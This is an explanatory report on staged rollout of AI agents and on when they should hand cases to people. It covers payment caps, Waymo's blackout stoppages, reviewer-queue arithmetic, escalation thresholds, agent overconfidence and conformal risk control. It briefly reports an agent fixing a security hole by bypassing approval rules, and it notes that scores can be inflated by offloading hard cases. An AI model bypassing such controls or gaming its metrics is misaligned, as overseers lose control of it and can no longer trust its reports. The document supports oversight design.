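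The expected loss depends on the number of cases, the failure rate and the cost of each failure. If the shop can't prove that the rate is low, it can lower the cost with a payment limit like the new clerk's. After 250 clean cases, the rate of wrong payments could still be as high as 1.2 percent. Over the next 10,000 cases, that would mean up to about 120 wrong payments, which could cost £12,000 at a limit of £100. To raise the limit to £1,000 without risking a larger loss, the shop would have to show a rate below 0.12 percent, which takes about 2,500 clean cases, ten times as many.

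A shop with a strict enough cap doesn't need to estimate the failure rate. If ordinary software stops the agent after 20 payments a day of up to £100 each, the shop can't lose more than £2,000 a day in refunds, even if every payment is wrong. If a clerk reviews the payments each evening and can halt the agent, a fault she recognises costs the shop no more than one day's payments. The agent does useful work while evidence about it builds up, and the shop can relax the cap as that evidence lowers the upper limit on the failure rate.

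GitLab's guidance for software agents is similar. An agent that only explains an error needs less proof than one that changes a live system. For the latter, GitLab wants strict authorisation, a way to reverse the change and a much higher reliability threshold. Where unpredictable behaviour is unacceptable, it recommends having the agent write a deployment script and a separate, predictable system run it. The agent's output may still vary, but a reviewer can check the script before it runs. GitLab also treats some controls as absolute, so an agent that fixes a security hole by bypassing the approval rules fails, however much time it saves elsewhere.

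Payment caps don't protect the customer with the dangerous kettle, because the harm comes from the agent failing to hand the case over. The shop could send every message that mentions a shock, smoke or a burn straight to a person, and have a clerk search the day's closed cases each evening for safety complaints worded differently. These measures would catch many of the agent's misses within a day, but a day may be too long when someone is still using the kettle. If a single miss could cause serious injury before anyone could intervene, neither 250 clean cases nor a low payment limit would justify letting the agent decide alone.

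## Will the escalation path hold when the agent is used widely?

Sending every dangerous case to a person helps only if someone is free to take it, which is usually true in a small live stage. At full rollout, a single event can make an agent escalate hundreds of cases at once, and an escalation path that worked well in the pilot can leave people waiting for an hour or more. The organisation can find this weakness during the small stage by deliberately overloading the path.

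Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, then waits for an answer. The uncertainty that prompts the request is an escalation trigger, and the remote worker is the start of the escalation path.

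Three days later, Waymo said in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage. But confirmation requests spiked and piled up, and some cars stood in the road while they waited. Waymo said the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It was now refining the rule to match its current scale.

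Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above usual. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to their depots. Waymo did not explain why the surge came five hours into the outage.

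The company had at first refused to give the CPUC the number of stoppages in public, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. In the filing, it disclosed that 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops, an average of about two per car. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

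The car drove on by itself after over 96 percent of the stops, so somebody had to retrieve it in at most 63 cases. Waymo's count includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and probably spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks that busy staff left many more unrecorded.

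At a city hearing in March, Waymo said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline. So the line for reporting a stuck car failed at the same time as the system for getting it moving. The hotline had also failed in an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

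The 5 p.m. surge doesn't explain every problem. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic, at a time when Waymo says its cars were coping.

### What Waymo and the state changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. It told the March hearing that it had added a system for handling urgent problems first and more training for hotline staff, but it would not say when it would add capacity or how many remote workers it had for each car. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) had put the number on duty worldwide in February at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That figure doesn't show how many were available on the night of the blackout.

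The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, said they were looking into the incident. Their main documents since then set rules and grant approvals but don't include a finding on what went wrong. New rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency services and two minutes to direct their cars out of a zone that officials have closed. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

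In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. They found the answer responsive and approved an expansion of the service, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout and objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled this outside the scope of their review because the DMV is responsible for road safety. Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, and lists no item on stoppages. The DMV did order Waymo off California's freeways in November, but that followed trouble in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

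Waymo's cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026, after the company had made its fixes. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis waiting behind one disabled car while human drivers slowly realised they had to overtake. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Marking a region as blacked out does nothing about a queue behind a broken-down car, so preparing only for the last failure may leave a company unprepared for a different one.

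### How a robotaxi resembles a software agent

Like a robotaxi, a software agent can stop when in doubt, ask a person and wait. All copies of the agent run much the same software and share one pool of reviewers. If an event confuses one copy, it will probably confuse the others at about the same time. For example, a fault in a courier's tracking system might leave thousands of parcels without a delivery record, and every refund request about them would then set off the refund agent's missing-data trigger.

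The biggest difference is that a waiting car takes up road space. It holds up other traffic, including other robotaxis, and the congestion may lead to more requests for help. A paused refund mostly affects one customer, but some software agents can block others too, for example by locking a stock record or reserving the last hotel room while they wait.

Resolving a case after the handover is also harder with a car. Waymo's remote workers give advice and do not drive. Some could prompt a stopped car to move out of its lane at 2 miles per hour, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that they had never done so outside training. If advice fails, somebody has to go to the car, whereas a clerk can finish a refund from her desk.

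Software has its own disadvantage, because companies can roll it out faster. A robotaxi company has to obtain and equip each additional car, but a company testing a software agent on one customer in twenty can switch it on for everyone overnight.

### The arithmetic of the queue

A hypothetical travel company tests a booking-change agent on one customer in twenty. The agent escalates an average of 12 cases an hour, and each takes a reviewer 10 minutes, which is enough work to fill two reviewers' time. But cases arrive unevenly and reviewers can't work ahead in quiet periods, so two would fall behind. The company has three, who can clear 18 cases an hour.

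At full rollout the agent escalates 240 cases an hour. The company employs 44 reviewers, who can clear 264.

| | Pilot | Full rollout | Full rollout during a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 12 | 240 | 720 |
| Reviewers | 3 | 44 | 44 |
| Cases they can clear per hour | 18 | 264 | 264 |
| Average wait | About 4 minutes | About 1 minute | Keeps growing |

The average waits come from Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes cases arrive independently. On an ordinary day, average waits are shorter at full rollout than in the pilot, even though the team's capacity is only 10 percent above demand, compared with 50 percent in the pilot. With a large number of unrelated cases, the random peaks and lulls mostly cancel out. A manager who looks only at average waits could reasonably conclude that the team is large enough, or even too large.

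When a storm closes several airports, many cases share a cause. Requests triple to 720 an hour, and the backlog grows by 456 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits about an hour and three-quarters. If the storm then ends and requests fall back to 240 an hour, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 24 cases an hour, so clearing it takes 19 hours. If the company instead pauses the agent and no new requests come in, the reviewers can clear the backlog in less than two hours.

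The same storm would look manageable in the pilot. Requests would rise from 12 to 36 an hour, and the three reviewers could keep up with help from three colleagues at the next desk. At full rollout, keeping up would take 120 reviewers, 76 more than the company has.

The calculation doesn't account for customers who write again when they hear nothing, or for reviewers who tire, and both could make the queue worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make Waymo's delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers might have had to free particular cars first.

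### What a small stage can still test

A deliberate surge in the pilot can reproduce the load on each reviewer during the storm, even though the pilot can't produce 720 requests an hour. In the storm, 44 reviewers would each receive about 16 requests an hour. The pilot's three reviewers would get the same load from 49 requests an hour, made up of the usual 12 real ones and 37 planted ones. The company could run the surge for an hour, with extra staff ready to step in if real customers wait too long.

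Some parts of the escalation path are the same size in the pilot as in the full rollout, such as the software that assigns cases and the one supervisor who settles disputes. The company can test the software by sending it 720 simulated requests an hour and having simulated reviewers answer them. A paper exercise is cheaper than a live test for the supervisor and outside organisations. SFMTA wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies through paper exercises and, where an agency asks, on the road. It also wants the requirements to increase with fleet size.

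The surges should have different causes, because each cause may break a different part of the path. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after a company responds poorly to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake.

**Missing reviewers.** The travel company can test the effect of absences by sending one of its three reviewers home without notice. The other two can clear 12 cases an hour with no capacity to spare, so any busy spell creates a delay that they may not make up. At full rollout, if five of the 44 reviewers are ill, the remaining 39 can clear only 234 cases an hour and fall behind even on an ordinary day.

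An event that increases requests may also leave fewer reviewers available. A storm could keep them at home or cut off their internet. Waymo's own facilities lost power during the blackout, so it began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations. A company can test its backup during a small live stage by taking the main review team offline for an hour.

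The agent's default behaviour while it waits has to be safe for the longest likely wait. A car that pauses at a junction for five seconds does little harm, but after ten minutes it may be blocking an ambulance. Smith has argued for years that standards should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. He says a system that pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop.

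For the travel agent, a safe default might be to keep the customer's existing booking until a reviewer confirms the new one, and to tell her how long that may take. If the agent has reserved a seat on another flight, the company needs to know what happens when the reservation expires. It can test this by leaving some planted cases unanswered for two hours. The default should also depend on the danger. A customer whose kettle has given her a shock needs an immediate message telling her to stop using it, however long the queue is.

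During the storm, 480 of the 720 hourly requests are extra ones caused by flight cancellations. If one reviewer decides what to offer these passengers and software applies that decision to all 480 requests, the team can handle the other 240. A wrong decision would affect hundreds of customers, so the reviewer should read a few of the cases before deciding.

Grouping can also hide a case that needs separate attention, such as a child travelling alone. The company can put ten such exceptions among the planted requests and count how many the software wrongly groups with the rest. It can use the same cases to test whether urgent requests move ahead in the queue. If 36 of the 720 requests are urgent, the reviewers could easily handle those first. In a first-come, first-served queue, though, an urgent case that arrived an hour into the storm would wait well over an hour.

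If no customer should wait more than 15 minutes for a reviewer, the agent has to pause by the time 66 cases are waiting, the number that 44 reviewers clear in that time. The storm would fill such a queue in about nine minutes, so software has to pause the agent automatically. By comparison, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after its surge began. A limit below 66 would be safer, because cases already in progress can still be escalated after the pause.

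A pause also needs a plan for the work the agent leaves behind. The city received most of its reports about Waymo's cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because stopping new rides did not immediately clear the streets. If the travel company pauses its agent, customers will phone instead, and it may have cut its phone staff after the rollout. The company also has to tell the people affected about the pause. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes text messages in which the mayor was still asking at about 8:24 p.m. whether Waymo's cars were off the roads.

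### Fewer questions or more caution?

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests rather than speeding up the answers. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the March hearing that the company can now inform its fleet about a regional outage, so cars that reach dark traffic signals there don't need to request human help (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is far cheaper than keeping extra workers on duty for a rare event, but it removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution.

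The loss in safety depends on how often a remote worker would have stopped a car from crossing. Waymo did not give that rate in its blog post or filing. If workers would refuse one request in 1,000, dropping 2,000 requests would allow about two crossings that a person would have prevented, or about 100 if they would refuse one in 20.

Keeping the check can also cause harm, as it did when the ambulance was delayed. Overloaded reviewers are also likely to check less carefully, so the rule may have added less caution during the blackout than in small outages.

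A warning about a blackout resolves only part of the car's doubt. It can confirm that the signal is dead, but not whether other drivers are taking turns or whether a police officer is directing traffic, which is more likely in a blackout than on a normal day. Waymo noted that police had to manage some junctions by hand. A cautious change would therefore drop the question about the signal and keep the triggers for confusing traffic. Waymo could then have people check a random sample of the crossings that cars made without asking. The travel company could similarly stop asking whether the storm had really cancelled a flight, while still asking about passengers with medical needs. The next section, on thresholds, covers how far to relax such a trigger.

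Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance at seven companies, argued that safeguards should be much stricter for cars with no driver than for those with one. Nobody in a driverless car can correct a bad decision at a junction, so removing a remote check matters more in those cars.

A company can also keep every check and give the agent less work. If the travel company cut its agent's share of cases to a third during the storm, requests would fall from 720 to 240 an hour, which 44 reviewers can handle. The other customers would need another service, and many would have to wait. A robotaxi company would have to make the cut early, because cars it calls back during a blackout may have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out on the way to the depot.

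## How do the results change the agent?

After a limited live stage, an organisation can move a threshold, add or remove a trigger, give the agent a missing tool or fact, rewrite its procedure, improve the handover or narrow its range of tasks. The right change depends on why the agent made each error, and the organisation can't tell that from an error rate alone. Any of these changes can also cause errors in decisions that the agent used to get right, so the organisation has to repeat part of the test.

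### Finding the cause of each error

The right fix for unneeded escalations depends on why the agent made them. The refund shop ended its stage with 400 unneeded escalations and about 180 missed ones. Suppose the clerks find that half of the 400 concern missing parcels, and that the agent escalated them because it can't see the courier's records. Access to those records would let it check where the parcels are. If the manager instead decided that the agent was too cautious and loosened its triggers, it would decide those refunds without that information.

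| What the clerks find | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent hands over refunds when it is 90 to 95 percent sure, but it was right about 99 percent of them | Move the threshold |
| Customers describe burns and shocks, and no trigger covers injuries | Add a trigger |
| Messages in capitals count as distress, but most of these customers only want a quick refund | Remove the trigger |
| The agent escalates missing parcels because it can't see the courier's records | Give it the missing tool |
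| The agent gives up when a customer has no order number, although it could search by email address | Rewrite its procedure |
| The right cases reach the clerks, who then ask for photos that the customer has already sent | Improve the handover |
| The agent misjudges disputes over second-hand goods, however the shop words its instructions | Narrow its remit |

Sometimes the organisation's own policy is at fault. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models moderate online content and label the cases they were unsure about. One label meant that the evidence was inconclusive, for example because a video frame was ambiguous, and another meant that the guidelines did not settle the question. A senior reviewer should decide the cases with inconclusive evidence, but a gap in the guidelines needs a new guideline. If the shop's policy doesn't cover goods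 that break on the way back, a clerk can settle today's case, but the same question will come up again until the shop changes the policy. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a moderation vendor, and the labels come from the models themselves, so a shop that copied the idea should check a few labels by hand.

A trigger may also need a better design. In the customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), software keeps a running record of clarifications and requests for a person, and resets it when the subject changes. Fixed rules determine from this record whether a handover is appropriate, so a certain word in a message is not enough to trigger one. This could spare the clerks many unneeded escalations, but if the rules are too strict, customers will have to ask for a person several times.

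### Nubank's card-delivery agent

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank changed an agent that answers customers asking where their bank card is. The first version could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person, so it couldn't look up a delivery.

Nubank gave later versions of the agent a step-by-step procedure adapted from the one that human staff follow, and tools for tracking deliveries and looking up customer details. It also added a trigger that detects frustration and proactively hands the customer over to a person. Another version could reissue a card itself, which was the most common way to resolve these cases and had previously required a person. Because the trigger adds a reason to escalate and the reissue tool removes one, a change in the overall escalation rate would be weak evidence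 of whether either worked.

Nubank tried ten variants and launched each at 1 percent of traffic before giving it more. The best results were 37 points above the first version on customer satisfaction and 29 percentage points above it on self-service, the share of customers whose problem was solved without a person. Satisfaction was measured by transactional net promoter score, which is based on asking customers straight after a support contact whether they would recommend the service. The agent's score ended up 10 points below that of Nubank's human experts.

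Gupta and colleagues say that failures in offline tests prompted each of these changes. In those tests, language models scored real and simulated conversations against set criteria. When the scores revealed a failure, the team fixed the responsible part of the instructions and tested again. The team used live data mainly for slower, structural changes, such as adding a procedure when satisfaction lagged among one group of customers or when escalations rose after a product launch.

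The offline and live results were correlated. The two best versions cut the average failure rate in offline tests by about 20 to 25 points and had the largest live gains in satisfaction. Another version hardly improved offline and gained almost nothing live. This is useful evidence that offline tests can rank versions of an agent, though it covers only about ten versions. Nubank had also used offline scores to discard unpromising variants, so nobody knows whether some of those would have done well with customers. Gupta and colleagues don't report the number of conversations, the separate effect of each change or the rate of missed escalations, so their results can't show whether the frustration trigger picked the right customers.

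The judges made mistakes too. Even after tuning, four of them agreed with human analysts in only 73 to 89 percent of cases. An early version of one judge failed the agent for not collecting a delivery address, even though the customer had already confirmed the one on file. The right fix was to correct the judge, because changing the agent would have made it ask customers for information that Nubank already had.

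A higher satisfaction score doesn't always mean that the agent has improved, because Nubank scores the agent and its human staff separately. Suppose an agent scores 60 on 800 easy cases and −20 on 200 hard ones, for an average of 44. If it hands all the hard cases to people, its score rises to 60 even though its answers haven't improved. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between satisfaction and self-service. Handing over more cases probably doesn't explain the card-delivery result, since self-service rose as well.

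Card delivery also had the best automation result of Nubank's five cases. In the other four, satisfaction rose by 4.5 to 40 points, but self-service changed by between −1.5 and +7.5 points. The card-delivery agent may have gained more because its first version lacked the tools customers needed most.

### What should the threshold be?

The organisation can move a threshold in seconds, but it has to know where to put it. The shop got its 95 percent threshold from a rule in *Act or Escalate?* that assumes the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers miss errors, so a review is worth less than the rule assumes.

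Suppose a review costs the travel company $4, a wrong booking costs it $200, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the agent's errors. If the agent has a probability *p* of being wrong, acting alone costs $200*p* on average. Escalating costs $4 for the review plus $40*p* for the errors that the reviewer misses. Escalation is therefore cheaper when 4 + 40*p* < 200*p*, which means that *p* is above 2.5 percent. In general, the agent should escalate when

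probability of error × catch rate × cost of an error > cost of a review.

The threshold would be 2 percent with perfect reviewers and about 6.5 percent with the 31 percent catch rate that Beck and colleagues found for the hardest errors. Worse reviewers justify fewer escalations because there is little point in paying for a review that finds few errors. Improving the reviews would usually be better than accepting more mistakes.

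Reviewers can also introduce errors into cases that the agent got right. If they do this in 1 percent of such cases, the travel company's threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.7 percent.

The calculation is different when the recipient redoes the work instead of checking the agent's answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small AI model that can pass its task to a larger one, which may also be wrong. After finishing its own attempt, the small model should escalate if its probability of being right is below the larger model's probability minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. The same formula works for people. If a reviewer who redoes bookings is right 97 percent of the time, a review costs $4 and an error costs $200, the threshold is 0.97 − 4/200, or 95 percent. An agent with a 4 percent chance of error should then keep the case, because the reviewer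 would be only one percentage point more reliable and would cost $4. Earlier in a task, it can be worth waiting to escalate, because another step, such as checking the flight's status again, may resolve the doubt for less than the cost of a review.

No single threshold suits every case. If a certain mistake would cost $50,000, the formula puts the threshold for escalating at an error probability of 0.01 percent. Probably no agent can estimate its own errors that precisely, so a fixed rule that always hands these cases over to a person is safer.

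The cost of a review can also change. On a normal day, the $4 covers the reviewer's time. During a storm, each extra case also makes other customers wait, and if that delay costs $20, the threshold rises to 24/160, or 15 percent. Waymo's revised confirmation rule follows the same reasoning, since a stopped car does more harm in a blackout. An organisation should relax a trigger this way only for errors it can tolerate, and should set the emergency threshold in advance.

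### Can the agent's confidence be trusted?

The formula requires the agent's real probability of error, but the agent can only estimate it. An agent is calibrated if its estimates match its results, for example, if it is right in about 90 percent of the cases where it reports 90 percent confidence. To check this, reviewers can group audited cases by reported confidence and count how many the agent got right in each group.

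Suppose the travel agent reported 98 percent confidence in 200 audited cases and was right in 180. Its error rate in this group was 10 percent, four times the 2.5 percent threshold. But it would have kept all 200 cases, because it estimated its error rate at 2 percent. The company could correct this by having its software treat a reported confidence of 98 percent as 90 percent.

Agents usually seem to be overconfident, at least on hard tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three coding agents that succeeded in only 22 to 35 percent of their tasks, and all three overestimated their chances. In one example, an agent put the chance of success at 72 percent before any code was written, and another put it at 78 percent partway through. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's reported confidence was higher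 than its success rate on all five sets of tasks with each of three methods, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. An agent that handles routine refunds succeeds far more often, so its gap may be much smaller, but only its own audited cases can show that.

An average can hide large errors in both directions. In *Act or Escalate?*, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the true 78 percent. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points for one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points for one group of Wikipedia comments. The shop should therefore check calibration separately for each important type of case.

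Correcting the confidence scores helps only if the agent is less confident about the cases it gets wrong. If it reports 98 percent for everything, the shop can relabel that as 90 percent, but any threshold will still send either every case or none to a clerk. The agent then needs a better way to recognise its errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent when its confidence matches its eventual results. This made the agent better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The experiments used fairly small models in text-based simulations, so the method may not work as well when a customer sends a blurred photo.

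Shaikh argues that better calibration helps more than a better escalation rule, because no rule can catch an error that the agent is sure about. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, and the only test on real models used two small code-writing models. Still, the refund shop would probably gain more from finding out why its agent is confidently wrong than from raising its threshold from 95 to 96 percent.

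### Setting the threshold from audited cases

An organisation can also choose a threshold without trusting the agent's percentages. Bachar and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on cases they had set aside, added up the cost of errors and reviews at each, and kept the one with the lowest total. For this method, the agent's scores only need to rank cases roughly by risk.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) adds a guarantee to this approach by showing how to choose a threshold that keeps the average error rate on new cases at or below a target. The method needs a confidence score, a set of audited cases and a kind of error that never becomes more common as the threshold gets more cautious.

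Suppose the shop wants its agent to miss at most 5 percent of the cases that need a person. Clerks judge randomly chosen cases, both escalated and kept, until they have 250 that needed a person. The shop then tries different thresholds on these 250. At the most cautious setting, the agent hands over every case and misses none. As the shop relaxes the threshold, misses appear. The shop can keep relaxing it as long as

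(misses + 1) / (250 + 1) ≤ 0.05.

With 11 misses, the left side is 4.8 percent, and with 12 it is 5.2 percent, so the shop stops at 11. Adding 1 means counting the next, unseen case as a miss, which matters most when there are few audited cases. With only 18 audited cases, even no misses would give 1/19, or 5.3 percent, and the agent would have to hand over everything.

About 7.8 percent of the shop's cases needed a person, so clerks would have to judge roughly 3,200 cases to find 250 that did. The shop could reduce this work by setting the 5 percent target for misses as a share of all cases, but its agent's misses made up only 1.8 percent of all cases, so it would pass easily despite its low recall.

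*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It applies the method to agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each tap or message before the agent carries it out, and a threshold determines which actions go ahead. Feng and colleagues say that with a target of 1 percent, no more than 1 percent of the agent's autonomous actions will be harmful on average. But their formula divides harmful actions by all the actions the agent proposes, including those it doesn't carry out. If only half of the proposed actions go ahead, a rate of 1 percent under this formula could mean that 2 percent of the actions the agent takes are harmful.

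Meeting a safety target may also require many interruptions. Feng and colleagues' system had a rate of unnecessary interventions of 19.2 percent on a set of harmful tasks they wrote and 0.4 percent on matching harmless tasks. On another team's benchmark, the system's false-alarm rate was 53.9 percent. The shop should therefore report unnecessary escalations next to its target for missed ones.

The guarantee applies to the average over many possible sets of audited cases, so a particular shop's miss rate can still be above the target. With 250 cases and 11 misses, there is about a 40 percent chance that the agent's true miss rate is above 5 percent, though usually not by much. To be at least 95 percent sure that its own rate is below the target, the shop can allow only 6 misses.

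The method also assumes that future cases will resemble the audited ones. More precisely, the audited cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. According to *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), this may not hold in practice. The guarantee fails if the cases change with the season, or if customers learn which wording gets a refund without a check.

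Weighting can correct for a known change in the mix of cases. If kitchen appliances made up 20 percent of the audited cases but make up 40 percent of cases in December, each audited appliance case can count double. Feng and colleagues propose this for agents that move between apps. Weighting doesn't help with a kind of case that never appeared in the audit, or with appliance complaints that are harder than usual in December.

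Extra caution can cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars blocked the road while waiting for answers. The basic form of conformal risk control gives no guarantee for a measure of harm that can rise as the agent escalates more. The shop could use it to limit missed escalations, but would have to control waiting times separately.

### Why each change needs a new test

A change that fixes one behaviour can break another, and a developer who tests only the first can miss the damage. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the instructions of two small language models and tested each model on three kinds of task. With these rules, Qwen 2.5 passed 22 of 30 cases that required extracting information in a strict format, up from 4. But it passed only 9 of 30 cases that required answering questions from supplied documents and citing them, down from 26.

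The other model, Llama 3, did not collapse under the same rules. Its passes on the citation task rose from 19 to 22, a difference small enough to be chance. Commey wrote the tasks, instructions and checks alone, and current agents use far larger models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen to the refund agent. The experiment does show that a change can look harmless or helpful and still do damage elsewhere.

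Gupta and colleagues are more relaxed about small fixes. They keep the parts of their agent's instructions separate and say that changing one step of a procedure does not require retesting the entire prompt. This saves time and is reasonable for a correction such as rewording a greeting. But the model reads all of the instructions together, and Commey's results suggest that an addition meant to help in general can affect tasks its author didn't have in mind. Running a few hundred written cases after every change takes little effort, so there isn't much reason to skip them. Nubank itself puts a new version live only if its offline results are stable or better than before.

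Giving an agent a new tool can change how often it hands over to people, even if the confidence threshold stays the same. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, tend to make agents overconfident. If the shop gives its agent access to the courier's records, the agent may report higher confidence in every decision that uses them, including those where the record is wrong. Fewer cases would then fall below the threshold. Asking an agent about its uncertainty can also reduce its task success. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average task success was 28.6 percent with the simplest method of reporting uncertainty and 27.0 percent with the most elaborate.

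How much testing the organisation has to repeat depends on what it changes. If the shop moves only the threshold, replay can show which past cases would now go to a clerk, but not how those customers would react. A rewritten procedure changes what the agent says, so the shop has to run the written cases again and then do a canary release. A tool that lets the agent take a new kind of action, such as reissuing a card, should start in approval mode or with a low cap, because no earlier result covers that action. If there is enough traffic, it helps to make one change at a time, because a version with a new tool, trigger and procedure may do better overall even though one of the three does harm.

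The retest also needs cases that weren't used to adjust the agent. If the shop changes the agent's instructions until it passes all 250 audited cases, a perfect score on those cases proves very little. The shop could use some of the audited cases to choose a change and keep the rest to check the result.

### Why a new model reopens the stage

Replacing the model changes all of the agent's judgements, including when to ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* measured when eight models escalate. The researchers told each model how accurate a given kind of prediction usually was and asked whether it would act or escalate. From the answers, they estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. At 75 percent accuracy, the mini model would therefore usually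 act and the nano model would usually escalate. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

All eight models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may follow instructions about escalation more closely. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation and gave it more time to reason, it made the cheaper choice 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. They also trained a smaller model to work out the expected cost, and it chose correctly almost every time. But its accuracy fell to about 84 percent when they stopped telling it how accurate the predictions were, because it made up a figure instead. A refund agent doesn't usually get such a figure, so the shop would have to supply one from its audits. Limits that ordinary software enforces, such as the £100 rule, stay the same whichever model the shop uses.

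Nubank's switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 shows how a better model can fail at first. GPT-4.1 looked up the customer's details before answering, even though no instruction explicitly required it. GPT-5 followed its instructions more literally and skipped this step, so a customer asking about a late card might have got an answer that ignored her delivery record. Nubank added a rule requiring the lookup, and with that rule GPT-5 did better with customers and on every offline measure except brevity. Nubank now runs its full set of offline tests before changing models.

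When the shop changes models, it can reuse the clerks' judgements of customers' first messages, because whether a first message needs a person doesn't depend on which model reads it. The shop can run the new model on those messages and use its scores to set a new threshold before the model talks to any customers. Judgements about later points in a conversation are harder to reuse, because the new model might have asked different questions and received different answers. For those later points, the shop needs another limited live stage.

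## How have AI companies used limited releases to test when agents stop and ask?

AI companies have used limited releases mainly to learn what people do with an agent and where it fails, and have published few results on whether the agent asked at the right moment. The best figures on timing come from tests before release. Most people approved a dangerous command in a separate experiment, which provides the best evidence on whether users read an agent's requests. Meta tested a handover on real tasks but withdrew it within about a week after employees complained.

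### Meta's human callers

Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026. It can send emails, shop, book travel, and phone US businesses to book a haircut or check whether an item is in stock. Meta's employees began testing the calls in August. One reported that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI.

In mid-September, Meta turned on another option for half of its employees, letting Muse pass a request to a trained contractor, who then made the phone call. A vice-president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95 and 98 percent in some tests, according to a Reuters report based on internal company posts (*Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, carried by The Business Times). She said only that the AI's own rate was lower, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

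Koebler (2026) points out in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that it is also unclear how often, or when, Muse passed a call to a person. Muse may have handed over calls that had already failed, calls that seemed likely to fail, or some other selection, so nobody outside Meta can judge the trigger for handing over. If the contractors got the easier requests, that would also explain part of their success.

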